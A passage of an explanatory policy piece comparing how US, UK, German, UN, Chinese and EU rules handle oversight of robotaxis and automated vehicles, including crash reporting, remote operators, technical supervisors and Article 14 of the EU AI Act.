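NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those that kill someone or send someone to hospital. The order does not require them to report a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anything.

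The recall system gives NHTSA a way to deal with the closed-lane problem. A manufacturer that determines that its vehicles have a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days, even if no one has crashed. But the manufacturer is usually the first to judge whether several incidents amount to a defect. Infobae reports that Waymo notified the agency of the November incidents.

States decide who may run a driverless service. In California, a company needs approval from two regulators to run a paid robotaxi service. The DMV must approve a manufacturer's permit application before it can deploy autonomous vehicles on public roads, and the state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers, under criteria described in CPUC (2026).

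Since 2018, California has required driverless vehicles to have a communication link to remote staff, who must be able to talk to passengers if something goes wrong. The rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 add standards for remote operations personnel and require companies to report more data, according to Sierra Daily News. Police can also cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. A company may lose part or all of its permit if its fleet does not follow an official order to leave an area, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

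The DMV can now restrict one part of a service, which may be the most useful change. A California State Assembly analysis of the state's permit system notes that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator. A regulator may hesitate to close an entire service over a problem that affects only freeways. Freedom Bunker reports that the DMV used its new power in the November order, which let it act on a specific danger while people could still take a Waymo across town.

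### The United Kingdom

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, answers for how the vehicle drives. If no one in the vehicle is expected to take over, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey, which includes detecting problems and responding to them.

This is a better basis for dealing with closed lanes than a duty only to answer the vehicle's requests, because an operator that has to detect problems can't wait for the software to report them. The strength of the duty will depend on detailed regulations, including those on the equipment and staff an operator needs. The Act also makes it an offence for a company to withhold or falsify safety information, which addresses the kind of omission that damaged trust in Cruise.

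The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. It announced in 2025 that it would allow small passenger pilots from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme.

### Germany

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, which is separate from its newer rules for remote driving, requires a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the vehicle has stopped in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take any necessary safety measures. The supervisor needs a technical qualification, which for many will be an engineering degree. The owner must ensure that someone carries out the supervisor's duties and must store data about events such as interventions and faults.

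The law requires the supervisor to evaluate a manoeuvre when the vehicle proposes one and to deactivate the vehicle when it signals that this is necessary, but not to watch each vehicle continuously. The vehicle must stop rather than carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people. This sensibly limits the effect of a supervisor's mistake, but as with help on request, even a well-qualified supervisor may miss a problem that the vehicle does not signal.

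### International rules and China

WP.29, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations, was due to vote in June 2026 on a regulation for automated driving systems. Under the draft, a manufacturer would have to manage safety throughout the system's life, present a safety case, monitor its vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authority that approved them, which could withdraw approval. New UN regulations normally take effect about six months after the vote, so this one could not apply before about the start of 2027. Countries that use this approval system, including the UK, Germany and Japan, could then apply it. The United States could not use it directly because manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

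The draft emphasizes monitoring vehicles in service, which suits the freeway problem well. Tests before approval can't include every arrangement of cones, but reports from the road can reveal a mistake that many cars share. The benefit will depend on whether companies must report incidents that don't involve a crash, and on how quickly authorities act on those reports.

China relies on national guidelines and local rules. The Ministry of Transport's 2023 guidelines let fully autonomous taxis use remote safety operators in designated areas if the city government agrees, with at least one operator for every three vehicles. Shenzhen's 2022 regulations make the owner or manager of a driverless car responsible for its traffic violations. If a defect caused an accident, whoever pays compensation can seek to recover it from the manufacturer.

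A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but Green criticised this kind of requirement because it sets the number of people without testing their abilities. It also can't help cars that have lost their connection, as those in Wuhan may have. China's draft national standard goes further by covering that case.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements are close to the conditions for useful oversight.

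But Article 14 does not apply directly to road vehicles. The Act leaves these vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, and the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. A robotaxi company's immediate duties therefore come from vehicle law.

Delivery robots may be treated differently because many count as machinery. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 would cover a robot if its AI performs a safety function and machinery law requires an outside body to assess it. Article 14's duties do not yet apply. When they do, a stop button in a distant control room may not be enough for a robot crossing a road, because stopping there could leave it in the path of a car or a fire engine.
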